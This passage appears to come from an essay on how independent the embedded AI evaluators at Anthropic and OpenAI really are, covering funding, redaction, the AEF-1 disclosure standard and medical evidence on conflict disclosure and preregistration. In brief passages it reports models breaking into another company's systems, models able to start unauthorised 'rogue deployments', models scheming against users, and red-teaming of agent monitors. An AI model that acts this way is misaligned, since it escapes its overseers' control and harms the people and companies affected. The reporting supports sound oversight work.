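Access is harder to replace than tokens. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably write its report on the pilot while negotiating the terms of the fuller assessment.

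METR has acknowledged that this kind of dependence affected its work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Because METR needed good relations with the companies, it let them leave the exercise without publicity and set a high bar for contesting redactions. Readers would have no way to know if a fifth company had withdrawn after seeing an unfavourable draft, just as they cannot see the results of an unpublished drug trial.

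### Friends, former colleagues and future employers

The people who test models and the people who build them often know each other. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR added that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

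Evaluators and developers also recruit from the same small group of people. METR's Elizabeth Barnes wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR has to compete with frontier labs for staff. METR's staff could therefore take jobs at those labs later. In the expert-witness experiment, even a hint of future work may have swayed some of the forensic experts.

Transluce bars people from evaluating a developer if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependant. These minimum rules don't cover friendships or hopes of a future job. However, staff must report any potential conflict, and Transluce may then exclude them or check their work more closely. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it couldn't remove.

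OpenAI's protocols for outside assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which restrict what assessors can do for some time after an assignment. Cooling-off periods could discourage assessors from using an assessment to seek a job with the developer. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists them among the ways to protect a developer's trade secrets, and a clause written for that purpose might bar assessors from joining a competitor while still allowing them to join the developer.

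### Who can redact, delay or end the work?

Before the autumn of 2026, developers had let evaluators inside only briefly. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

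In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Сизов reported in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), that six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

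A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with OpenAI's terms for Transluce. Transluce has described its terms in detail.

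| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models, with selected tests and records |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data or model architecture | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
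| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can reveal about redactions | Whether it thinks they were justified | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the programme doesn't meet the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September. Each Transluce employee who takes part needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

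The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most, because outsiders can eventually test released models. A funding effect should also be largest for internal models, since nobody else can check the results. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, including the findings on internal models, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee. But the public will see only the part about released models.

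Delaying publication can serve a good purpose, because publishing a working attack before the developer has fixed the weakness could help criminals. The principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay with no fixed end would be more worrying, because a finding about a model loses much of its value once the developer has replaced that model.

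The announced terms let the developers decide whether the work continues. Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has there. Transluce's description of its terms doesn't cover what happens if OpenAI ends the pilot early.

A developer can also limit an assessment without ending it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. On 4 December, less than three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo may now be unable to reach a definite answer. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right seems to have worked in this case, since readers learned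 about the missing access, although disclosure couldn't make up for the missing results.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's November report

METR has published one large study from inside Anthropic, which shows how redaction works in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training, headcount and the use of AI.

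METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors develop AI faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, which is much more than the categories it announced in October would allow. The study began two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. The next METR report should show whether the narrower terms matter in practice.

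Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research would help competitors. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about which one is right. An evaluator's ties, such as METR's friendships, matter most in this situation because critics can't check the reasoning against the evidence.

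Redaction had mattered much less earlier in the year. In a March review of another Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) examined five redactions and thought that publishing each passage would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk.

### The evaluators' own standard

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on how developers should treat embedded evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

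- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.
- Developers bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
- Evaluators can publish their findings and evidence, subject only to a time-limited redaction process that protects critical interests such as privacy and security.
- Developers don't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can rely on staying funded if they reach them.
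- Evaluators get the same access as a developer's own highly privileged employees.

Some autumn arrangements clearly fall short of the standard. Transluce doesn't have employee-level access at OpenAI and can't publish what it finds in internal models. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November report, which goes well beyond protecting critical interests. Anthropic's October terms come closer to meeting the standard.

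The letter's rules on money are looser. Developers must not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. Evaluators may still accept ordinary fees, free tokens and donations from a developer's employees, so Transluce's 32% does not break these minimum rules.

The signatories, who all signed in a personal capacity, include the head of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff. These two have an interest in the letter's central request, that every frontier developer embed evaluators, because their organisations would do much of the evaluation work. But they also ask for conditions that would restrict themselves. Other signatories, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, aren't on the list as heads of evaluation groups. The Forum has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which Transluce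 will use to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

### Is the independence only an appearance?

Bak-Coleman's November essay responded to the letter's demand for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He traced the links from the Forum's twelve member organisations to AI companies and to charities in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of the movement's donors worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

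One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs a member organisation called Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. METR lists Longview's pooled funds among its supporters. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was a founding adviser to Transluce.

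Bak-Coleman compares this arrangement to one in which investors in BP and Shell fund a charity, the charity sets up an environmental inspector, and staff move among all three. Few people would accept that routing the money through a charity made the inspector independent. Developers already test their models internally, so the reason to bring in outside evaluators is that the public can trust them more. Bak-Coleman argues that if the public has no good reason to trust them more, the outside evaluators have only manufactured the appearance of independence.

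The ties are real, and the organisations' own pages confirm several of them. But Bak-Coleman's comparison with oil companies overlooks the donors' motives. An oil investor would presumably want the inspector to find little pollution, whereas many donors to AI evaluation give because they expect it to find danger. Bak-Coleman dismisses predictions that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims". If shared donors influence the results, the results could therefore be too alarming rather than too reassuring, and he doesn't say which he expects. Curi reported in September that critics were attacking some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism.

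He expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold theirs. Selling shares removes a financial interest but not friendships or loyalty to a shared view of AI, and he is right that it does little for public trust if outsiders can't verify the sale.

A better argument for nonprofit evaluators' independence is that donors don't control what they write. Transluce refuses any funding that would give a funder editorial control or forbid a line of research. The medical evidence gives this argument some support, because the exaggerated benefits appeared in trials that funders had probably influenced, not in commercially funded trials in general. But the forensic experts favoured the side that hired them even though nobody controlled their scores.

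Defenders can also point out that few people know how to test the most advanced models, and most of them have worked with or near the companies that build them. Banning all such ties might leave independent evaluators who miss problems. The shortage of experts explains why the ties exist, but they can still do harm.

The ties are more worrying because evaluators lack settled methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has an established way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Evaluators have to rely more on judgement when there is no agreed method, and the forensic experts' bias was larger on the scoring tool that left more to judgement. Cotra proposes making the evidence public so that others can judge it, which the redactions at Anthropic prevented.

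### Have they published findings that developers disliked?

Evaluators have repeatedly contradicted the developers who gave them access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

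METR also objected to how Anthropic described the speed-up from AI. Anthropic's public August report called it significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that it was plausible the company had exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have had no reason to raise this objection.

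METR's own estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving is harder to classify, because Anthropic may not have minded the result. METR's best estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's chief executive had already warned in September that AI was speeding up AI development, and rapid improvement may also appeal to investors. More reassuringly, METR published the range it got from other reasonable analyses, 1.1 to 2.9, and reported that the figure fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. A vendor trying to promote its product would more likely publish only the most favorable figure.

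80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) summarises the conclusion of the exercise with four developers, which was that AI models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", running without permission in pursuit of their own goals. It adds that the models were still too bad at key steps to do meaningful damage. *Apollo Research's Scheming research* lists a 2024 study of six leading models, several of which could scheme against their users when researchers strongly nudged them towards a goal.

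METR (2026) also published both its original review of Anthropic's February risk report and an updated one, listed the differences, and explained that it expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. Readers can therefore see how METR's criticism changed during discussions with the company and judge whether METR softened its view or Anthropic fixed the problem.

These findings are good evidence that developers don't dictate what evaluators conclude. They are much weaker evidence against donor influence, because a donor who worries about AI would probably welcome most of them. They also don't rule out an effect from evaluators' dependence on developers, since METR might have written a harsher report if it would never need access again.

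### Nobody has measured the bias

No published study has measured whether the results of METR, Apollo Research or Transluce are biased towards the interests of their donors or the developers they depend on. These ties create conflicts of interest but don't show that the results are biased, and a list of awkward findings doesn't rule bias out. Medical researchers could look for funding bias by comparing hundreds of trials with different sponsors. Embedded evaluators have produced only a few reports, each using information that no other outsider has seen, so there is usually nothing to compare them with.

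Tests of released models offer a better chance of detecting donor influence. If donors influence Transluce, it should rate Anthropic's models more favourably, relative to OpenAI's, than METR does, because METR refuses donations from both companies' employees. Comparing the gap between the two companies' ratings at each evaluator would cancel out any real difference between the models, provided that both evaluators tested the same versions for the same risks. METR's social ties and free tokens make it an imperfect control, so a government institute with no such ties would be a useful third tester.

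## Does disclosing conflicts of interest reduce bias?

METR and Transluce both publish information about their ties to AI developers, and neither could easily cut every tie. Disclosure is a popular remedy because it is easy and prohibits nothing. It could lead evaluators to behave better, perhaps by dropping a tie they would be embarrassed to declare. It could also lead readers to trust a conflicted report less, so that a biased result misleads fewer people. The experimental evidence for both effects is weaker than the popularity of disclosure suggests.

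### What medical researchers have to declare

Many medical journals use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), on which authors declare who supported the work and other relationships from the past 36 months, such as consulting fees and shares. The form depends on their honesty and memory. Open Payments, a public US database launched in 2014, provides a partial check on American doctors. Companies report their payments to doctors, so anyone can compare a doctor's declaration with the companies' records. No similar database covers the money and free computing that AI developers give to evaluators.

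*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version of CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials. Under item 5a, authors report their funding and other support, such as a supply of drugs, and the funder's role in the trial's design, conduct, analysis and reporting. Under item 5b, they report their own conflicts of interest, financial or otherwise.

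The funder's role is the most useful part of a disclosure, because a funder's influence over a trial seems to matter more than the money it provides. But CONSORT doesn't limit that role, so a company can satisfy item 5a by stating that it designed the trial, analysed the data and wrote the article. Hopewell and colleagues say that CONSORT isn't meant for grading a trial's quality.

### Advisers who disclosed a conflict gave more biased advice

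In the best-known experiment on disclosure, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*) had students guess how much money was in jars of coins. The guessers saw the jars briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received a suggestion from another student, the adviser, who had examined the jars more closely.

Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was high, which gave them a conflict of interest. The researchers told some guessers about this conflict but not others. The table gives the average amounts.

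| Adviser's incentive | Adviser's suggestion | Guesser's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16.5 | $14.2 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.2 | $16.8 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.2 | $18.1 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by about $4. Guessers went $6.1 below the suggestion when they knew about the conflict, compared with $3.4 when they didn't. This extra discount of $2.7 was smaller than the $4 increase, so their estimates still rose. Disclosure also reduced the guessers' earnings and increased the advisers'.

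Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. The advisers may have expected guessers to discount the advice and raised their suggestions to compensate. They may also have felt that guessers who had been warned were solely responsible for their own mistakes.

An AI evaluator has more to lose than a student in the coin experiment who will never meet the guesser again, because it publishes under its own name and its competitors can sometimes repeat its tests. The experiment is therefore good evidence that disclosure can backfire, but not that it usually does.

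Later experiments had mixed results. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) again found harmful effects. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) used a different advice game and found neither harm nor benefit. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid one, and their advice was less biased.

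The last result suggests that disclosure works better on conflicts that an evaluator can avoid. For example, a nonprofit can turn down a donation that would look bad in its annual figures. Disclosure can't lead a guardrail maker to avoid its conflict in this way, because the company will still want its own guardrail to win.

### Do readers become more sceptical?

Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested the second aim in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*. They sent American internists abstracts describing trials of made-up drugs, and 269 responded. The trials had high, medium or low rigour. The researchers randomly varied whether an abstract named a drug company as the funder, named the publicly funded National Institutes of Health (NIH), or had no funding statement.

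Doctors trusted the same trial less when told a company had funded it. Their odds of giving a higher rating were 37% lower for rigour and 29% lower for confidence in the results than when the abstract had no funding statement. Their odds of being more willing to prescribe the drug were about half those for an NIH-funded trial. If half the doctors would have prescribed it after reading about an NIH-funded trial, about a third would have after reading about an identical company-funded one.

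The doctors were wrong to rate the methods of company trials as less rigorous, because the methods were identical. It could still be sensible for them to be less willing to act on the result, since a company may have other trials it hasn't published. But they discounted rigorous company trials about as much as weak ones, so a company would have gained little extra trust by running a better trial.

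In *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials* (2024), Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues cite this experiment and worry that doctors undervalue company-funded trials. Like the Cochrane reviewers, they found that company-funded trials were more often blinded, in a sample of 1,533 trials from three leading journals. They conclude that doctors should judge a trial by its methods rather than its funder.

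That advice would work only if bias were always visible in a study's methods, and selective publication is not. In the same sample, 82% of company-funded trials had a positive main result, compared with 54% of the others.

Disclosure had no visible effect in a trial with real manuscripts. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), John, Loewenstein and colleagues randomly assigned 838 reviewers at an emergency medicine journal to see or not see authors' full disclosure forms before rating 1,480 manuscripts.

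Reviewers who saw the disclosure forms gave manuscripts an average score of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from those who didn't. When the authors had declared a conflict, reviewers who saw the forms gave slightly higher scores, averaging 2.96 compared with 2.85. The 95% interval for that difference runs from -0.05 to 0.26, so disclosing a conflict is unlikely to have lowered scores much.

The two studies measured different things. Peer reviewers had the whole manuscript and scored its quality, which a conflict doesn't change. The doctors in Kesselheim's study had to decide whether to prescribe based on only a short abstract, where the funder's name stood out. Readers may therefore respond more to a disclosure in the summary than to one on a separate form. The consultancy ML6 mentioned its link with Cisco only in an author's biography, where few readers would have connected it to Cisco's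 win.

### How large should the discount be?

Even an attentive reader doesn't know how much to discount a result for a disclosed conflict of interest. Suppose a reader thinks a guardrail has a 50% chance of being better than its competitor, and it then wins a published test. The table shows how much the win should change the reader's mind under three hypothetical sets of testing practices.

| Kind of tester | Published tests won if the product is better | Published tests won if it isn't | Chance that a winning product is better |
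|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Somewhat biased | 90% | 40% | 69% |
| Wins almost regardless | 98% | 90% | 52% |

The last column is the second column divided by the sum of the second and third. A reader who learns that the vendor ran the test should use a lower row of the table, but the disclosure doesn't show which one. Since eight of nine guardrail makers came first on their own headline measure, the bottom row probably fits that market best.

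Details of the testing would help readers more than the vendor's name. In the earlier example of a vendor with 27 independent tests to choose from, a reader who knew that number and the noise could subtract the expected 10 points. A reader told only that the vendor funded the test would have to guess how much to subtract, anywhere from 0 to 20 points.

A real disclosure by METR has the same problem. METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, and put a "note on independence" at the top. The work was unpaid, and METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR also lists its evidence, most of which came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access.

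This note is unusually informative because readers can see which evidence depends on Anthropic's word. They still can't tell what Anthropic changed in the text, if anything, though publishing the draft beside the final version would show this. METR did publish two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report.

### AEF-1, the evaluators' disclosure standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published a disclosure standard for AI evaluators, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, with a checklist on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) notes that METR staff contributed to the standard, which covers independence, access and transparency.

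Some of the people who wrote AEF-1 work for organisations that use it. Editors set most disclosure rules at medical journals, and they can reject an article if its authors refuse to comply. An evaluator that publishes on its own website has no editor to enforce such rules.

Section 2.2 bars the developer of the system under test from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict of interest policy. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, and the checklist includes specific questions, such as whether staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

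The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter adds minimum terms for embedded evaluators on payment and editorial control. Evaluators' policies on payment differ. METR refuses AI companies' money, but Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should generally charge a fair market price. Apollo refuses other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates. SecureBio, which assesses AI models, asks some companies to cover its costs. Transluce requires both sides to disclose a payment, even when the developer uses the result to satisfy a regulator.

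The most detailed criticism of AEF-1 is Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). It describes a hypothetical evaluator, Andy, who co-founded an AI company with his sister. Andy gives her his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation group with money from a charity belonging to their father, who was asked to invest in the company. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and accepts the job. According to Bak-Coleman, none of the specific questions in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

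Section 2.4's general duty to disclose would arguably cover all of them, though, so his criticism is mainly about the questions. It still matters, because an evaluator who has to decide alone what counts as "relevant" can honestly overlook a friendship or an old job, but would have to answer a direct question about either.

He also complains that the standard runs to about 19 pages, while the ICMJE's policy takes about one, and that nearly all of the standard's 39 references are about AI. The length is a minor issue, but neglecting the medical literature matters because medical journals and guideline panels already have rules for several of the gaps he found.

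### Past employers and job offers

AEF-1's question about employment covers only people who work for the developer or a competitor at the time of the evaluation, so someone who left the developer last month can truthfully answer "no". Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, where authors declare competing interests from the 48 months before submission.

Bak-Coleman gives two examples of evaluators who had worked for a company they later evaluated. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR, which lists him among its technical staff, and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among other companies. Bak-Coleman says the AEF-1 checklist in that report doesn't include Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to OpenAI's report on its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce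 report that evaluated GPT-4o.

A *PNAS*-style rule would have let both men do the work but required the report to disclose the connection, instead of leaving readers to find it on personal websites and in lists of contributors. Former employees might be biased for or against their old employer, since some leave on good terms and others don't.

Job talks are more worrying because the company can still decide whether to give the reward. According to Bak-Coleman, one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist answer for simultaneous employment was "No". That was correct, since the evaluator didn't work there yet. He cites the disclosures in METR's report, so METR apparently told readers about the talks although the checklist question didn't require it.

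Nature's journals would also require this disclosure, because they count "anticipated employment" as a competing interest. But disclosure seems too weak a remedy here. So few people worked on METR's assessment that one person's judgement could have affected it a lot, and readers can't check that judgement against the evidence Anthropic redacted. Taking the evaluator off the project until the talks ended would have protected readers better, although a small group may struggle to find a replacement.

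### Competitors' stakes

The rule on control in section 2.2 applies to the developer under test, not to its competitors. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaking that section. Section 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding, but section 2.2 would not forbid it.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, it could profit both from Goodfire's success and from findings that make OpenAI's models look unsafe. He notes that the public announcements establish the investment and the assessment agreement, but not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An investor with a small stake often has little say in a company's daily work.

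Anthropic's own criteria for independence don't cover this case either. Under them, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but here a competitor of that company bought equity in the evaluator.

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member's tie to a company is relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one in the guideline. Members with a relevant tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Under a similar rule for AI, Goodfire's engineers could explain what they found inside OpenAI's models, but assessors with no funding from an OpenAI competitor would decide how serious the findings were.

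A voting rule also avoids the main weakness of disclosure, because it works even if no reader knows how much to discount for a conflict of interest. Apollo Research applies the same principle by excluding anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Bak-Coleman also objects that donors to evaluators can own undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR and Transluce have rules on donations from developers' employees, but these rules don't cover outside investors.

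Medical reporting rules are hardly stricter on this point. CONSORT's item 5a covers who funded the trial and what role they played, and item 5b covers the authors' conflicts, but neither covers a funder's shareholdings. If a charity that owned drug company shares funded a trial, the authors could satisfy the checklist by naming the charity and describing its role.

Health organisations have sometimes refused a funder altogether. In 2017, the World Health Organization said it would not work with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, a charity funded by the tobacco company Philip Morris, even though the source of its money was public knowledge. Bak-Coleman linked to the WHO's statement in his first essay.

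Full disclosure of donors' investments would be hard to enforce, because an evaluator can't audit its donors and many people own technology shares through a pension. A narrower rule could work, such as requiring anyone who supplies more than 5% of an evaluator's revenue to declare any direct holding in an AI developer above a fixed value. This would cover the donors whose departure would hurt the evaluator most.

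People involved in AEF-1 responded to Bak-Coleman's first essay by pointing him to the standard. The Forum does not appear to have replied publicly to the second, published on 3 December 2026. Its members could fix the employment question by adding a few words about recent and expected jobs. They would find it much harder to fix another problem he raises, that evaluators may soften a report to get invited back. Nearly everyone who evaluates unreleased models has that conflict, so disclosing it wouldn't help readers choose between evaluators.

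### A model disclosure for a guardrail comparison

A vendor that compares its own guardrail with competitors' should disclose its interest and give readers enough detail to work out how much that interest could have changed the result. The example disclosure below is for an invented company that sells Guardrail A, and it should appear directly under the headline result.

> We sell Guardrail A, one of the four products in this comparison, and we paid for the test. Five of our employees designed it, ran it and wrote this report. All five own shares in our company, and one worked for the maker of Guardrail B until March 2025. We ran all four products on nine test sets between June and August 2026, and Guardrail A came first on four. Our headline figure, a lead of 11 points, comes from the set on which it did best, which we chose after seeing the results. On the other eight, it trailed the best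 competitor by an average of 1 point. The full results are in the appendix. We also include results from a smaller comparison in April, in which Guardrail A came second. We set three products to block 1% of harmless messages. Guardrail C has no adjustable threshold and blocked 0.2%, so our figures understate how well it would do at 1%. Our staff decided which messages were harmful before running any product. Two of the nine test sets, including the one behind our headline figure, contain material that we also used to train Guardrail A. We sent the settings and results to the other three makers four weeks before publication. The maker of Guardrail D asked us to change one setting, which raised its recall from 71% to 78%, and we report the higher figure.

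Few marketing departments would approve this, because the second paragraph largely undermines the headline. A vendor required to publish such a statement might choose a fairer headline figure instead. Disclosure would then improve the vendor's behaviour as well as the reader's judgement.

Outsiders could check much of the statement. Competitors know whether they received the results, and anyone with access to the products could rerun the nine test sets. But nobody outside the company could check whether April's comparison was the only other one.

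## Would preregistration work for AI evaluations?

A vendor can disclose all its interests and still leave out tests with unfavorable results. Outsiders can catch this only if they have a list of the vendor's tests made before the results came in. Medical researchers have had such a list since 2000, when the US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of clinical trials. Many researchers ignore its rules, but there is some evidence about its effects.

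### Registration, registered reports and mandatory reporting

Researchers can commit themselves in advance in several ways, and each blocks a different route to bias.

| Commitment | What it requires | What it prevents | What a sponsor can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | A public record of the trial and its main outcome before the first patient joins | Hiding the trial's existence, or switching its main outcome unnoticed | Never report the results |
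| Registered report | A journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone collects data | Journals rejecting dull results, and most outcome switching | Use this route only for trials it expects to win |
| Mandatory reporting | Results posted in a public registry by a deadline, whatever they show | Withholding results | Describe the results too favourably elsewhere |

None of these measures stops a company from testing its drug against a badly chosen dose of a competitor's drug, but critics can object early if the company publishes a detailed plan.

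Medical journals enforced trial registration by making it a condition of publication. The ICMJE, the editors' group behind the standard disclosure form, required trials starting from July 2005 to be registered before enrolment. A US law passed in 2007 also requires the sponsors of many drug trials to post their results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome.

### Did sponsors' drugs lose their advantage?

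Oostrom compared trials of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors and found that sponsorship raised a drug's reported efficacy by 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005, but by only about 0.07 in later ones. The 95% interval for the drop is roughly 0.02 to 0.29. The sponsorship effect was about zero in registered trials and 0.19 in unregistered ones, although that difference was borderline and could be due to chance.

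In the same years, the law on reporting results also passed (2007), and companies began publishing a larger share of their registered trials. The registered trials in her data took place about ten years later than the unregistered ones. When she tried to separate registration from publication, registered trials still showed a smaller effect, but the evidence was weaker (P = 0.11).

It's also unclear how registration would have reduced the effect. Oostrom measured the same standard outcomes in every trial, so a decline in outcome switching can't easily explain the drop. More complete publication could explain it, but results for most registered antidepressant trials were still missing from her data. Her finding is encouraging, but it doesn't show that registration alone would do the same elsewhere.

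### Too many results just past the line

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. If they report everything honestly, results just below that threshold should be about as common as results just above it. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) checked this for 4,810 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov.

In the 1,206 trials registered late, main results were 54% more common just inside the threshold for statistical significance than just outside it. The 3,604 trials registered on time showed no significant jump. Neither group showed a jump for secondary outcomes, which researchers have less reason to adjust. The difference between late and timely registration remained when Decker and Ottaviani compared trials by the same sponsor and controlled for features such as blinding.

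This is good evidence that researchers who register on time nudge borderline results less, although careful researchers may simply be more likely to register on time. It is much weaker evidence about selective publication. A company that always publishes the best of four trials, significant or not, won't produce a cluster of results at the 5% significance threshold, so the check would miss it.

The amount of detail in a registration also seems to matter. Decker and Ottaviani cite a study of economics experiments, which found that registration alone made no difference to signs of manipulated results, but that experiments with a complete analysis plan showed fewer signs. ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't require such a plan.

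### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials was registered before publication, and all the later ones were.

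Among the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, the success rate could have been similar to the earlier one. Withheld trials are a less likely explanation for the change, because the institute's large trials were nearly always published in journals.

However, according to the paper's own list, 18 of the 25 later trials had received funding before 2000, when the registry opened. Their researchers can only have registered them partway through, so registration can't have shaped their original plans. The later trials also tended to measure different outcomes. Ten of the 17 early successes concerned measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, while 21 of the 25 later trials measured events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes. This doesn't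 explain the whole change, since about half of the 14 early trials that measured such events succeeded, compared with one of the 21 later ones. But ordinary treatment may have improved by then, leaving new drugs less room to help, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate that from the effect of registration.

*Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, a comparison of trials in medical journals, found a smaller gap in the same direction. Main results were favourable in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%).

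### Rules that few people enforce

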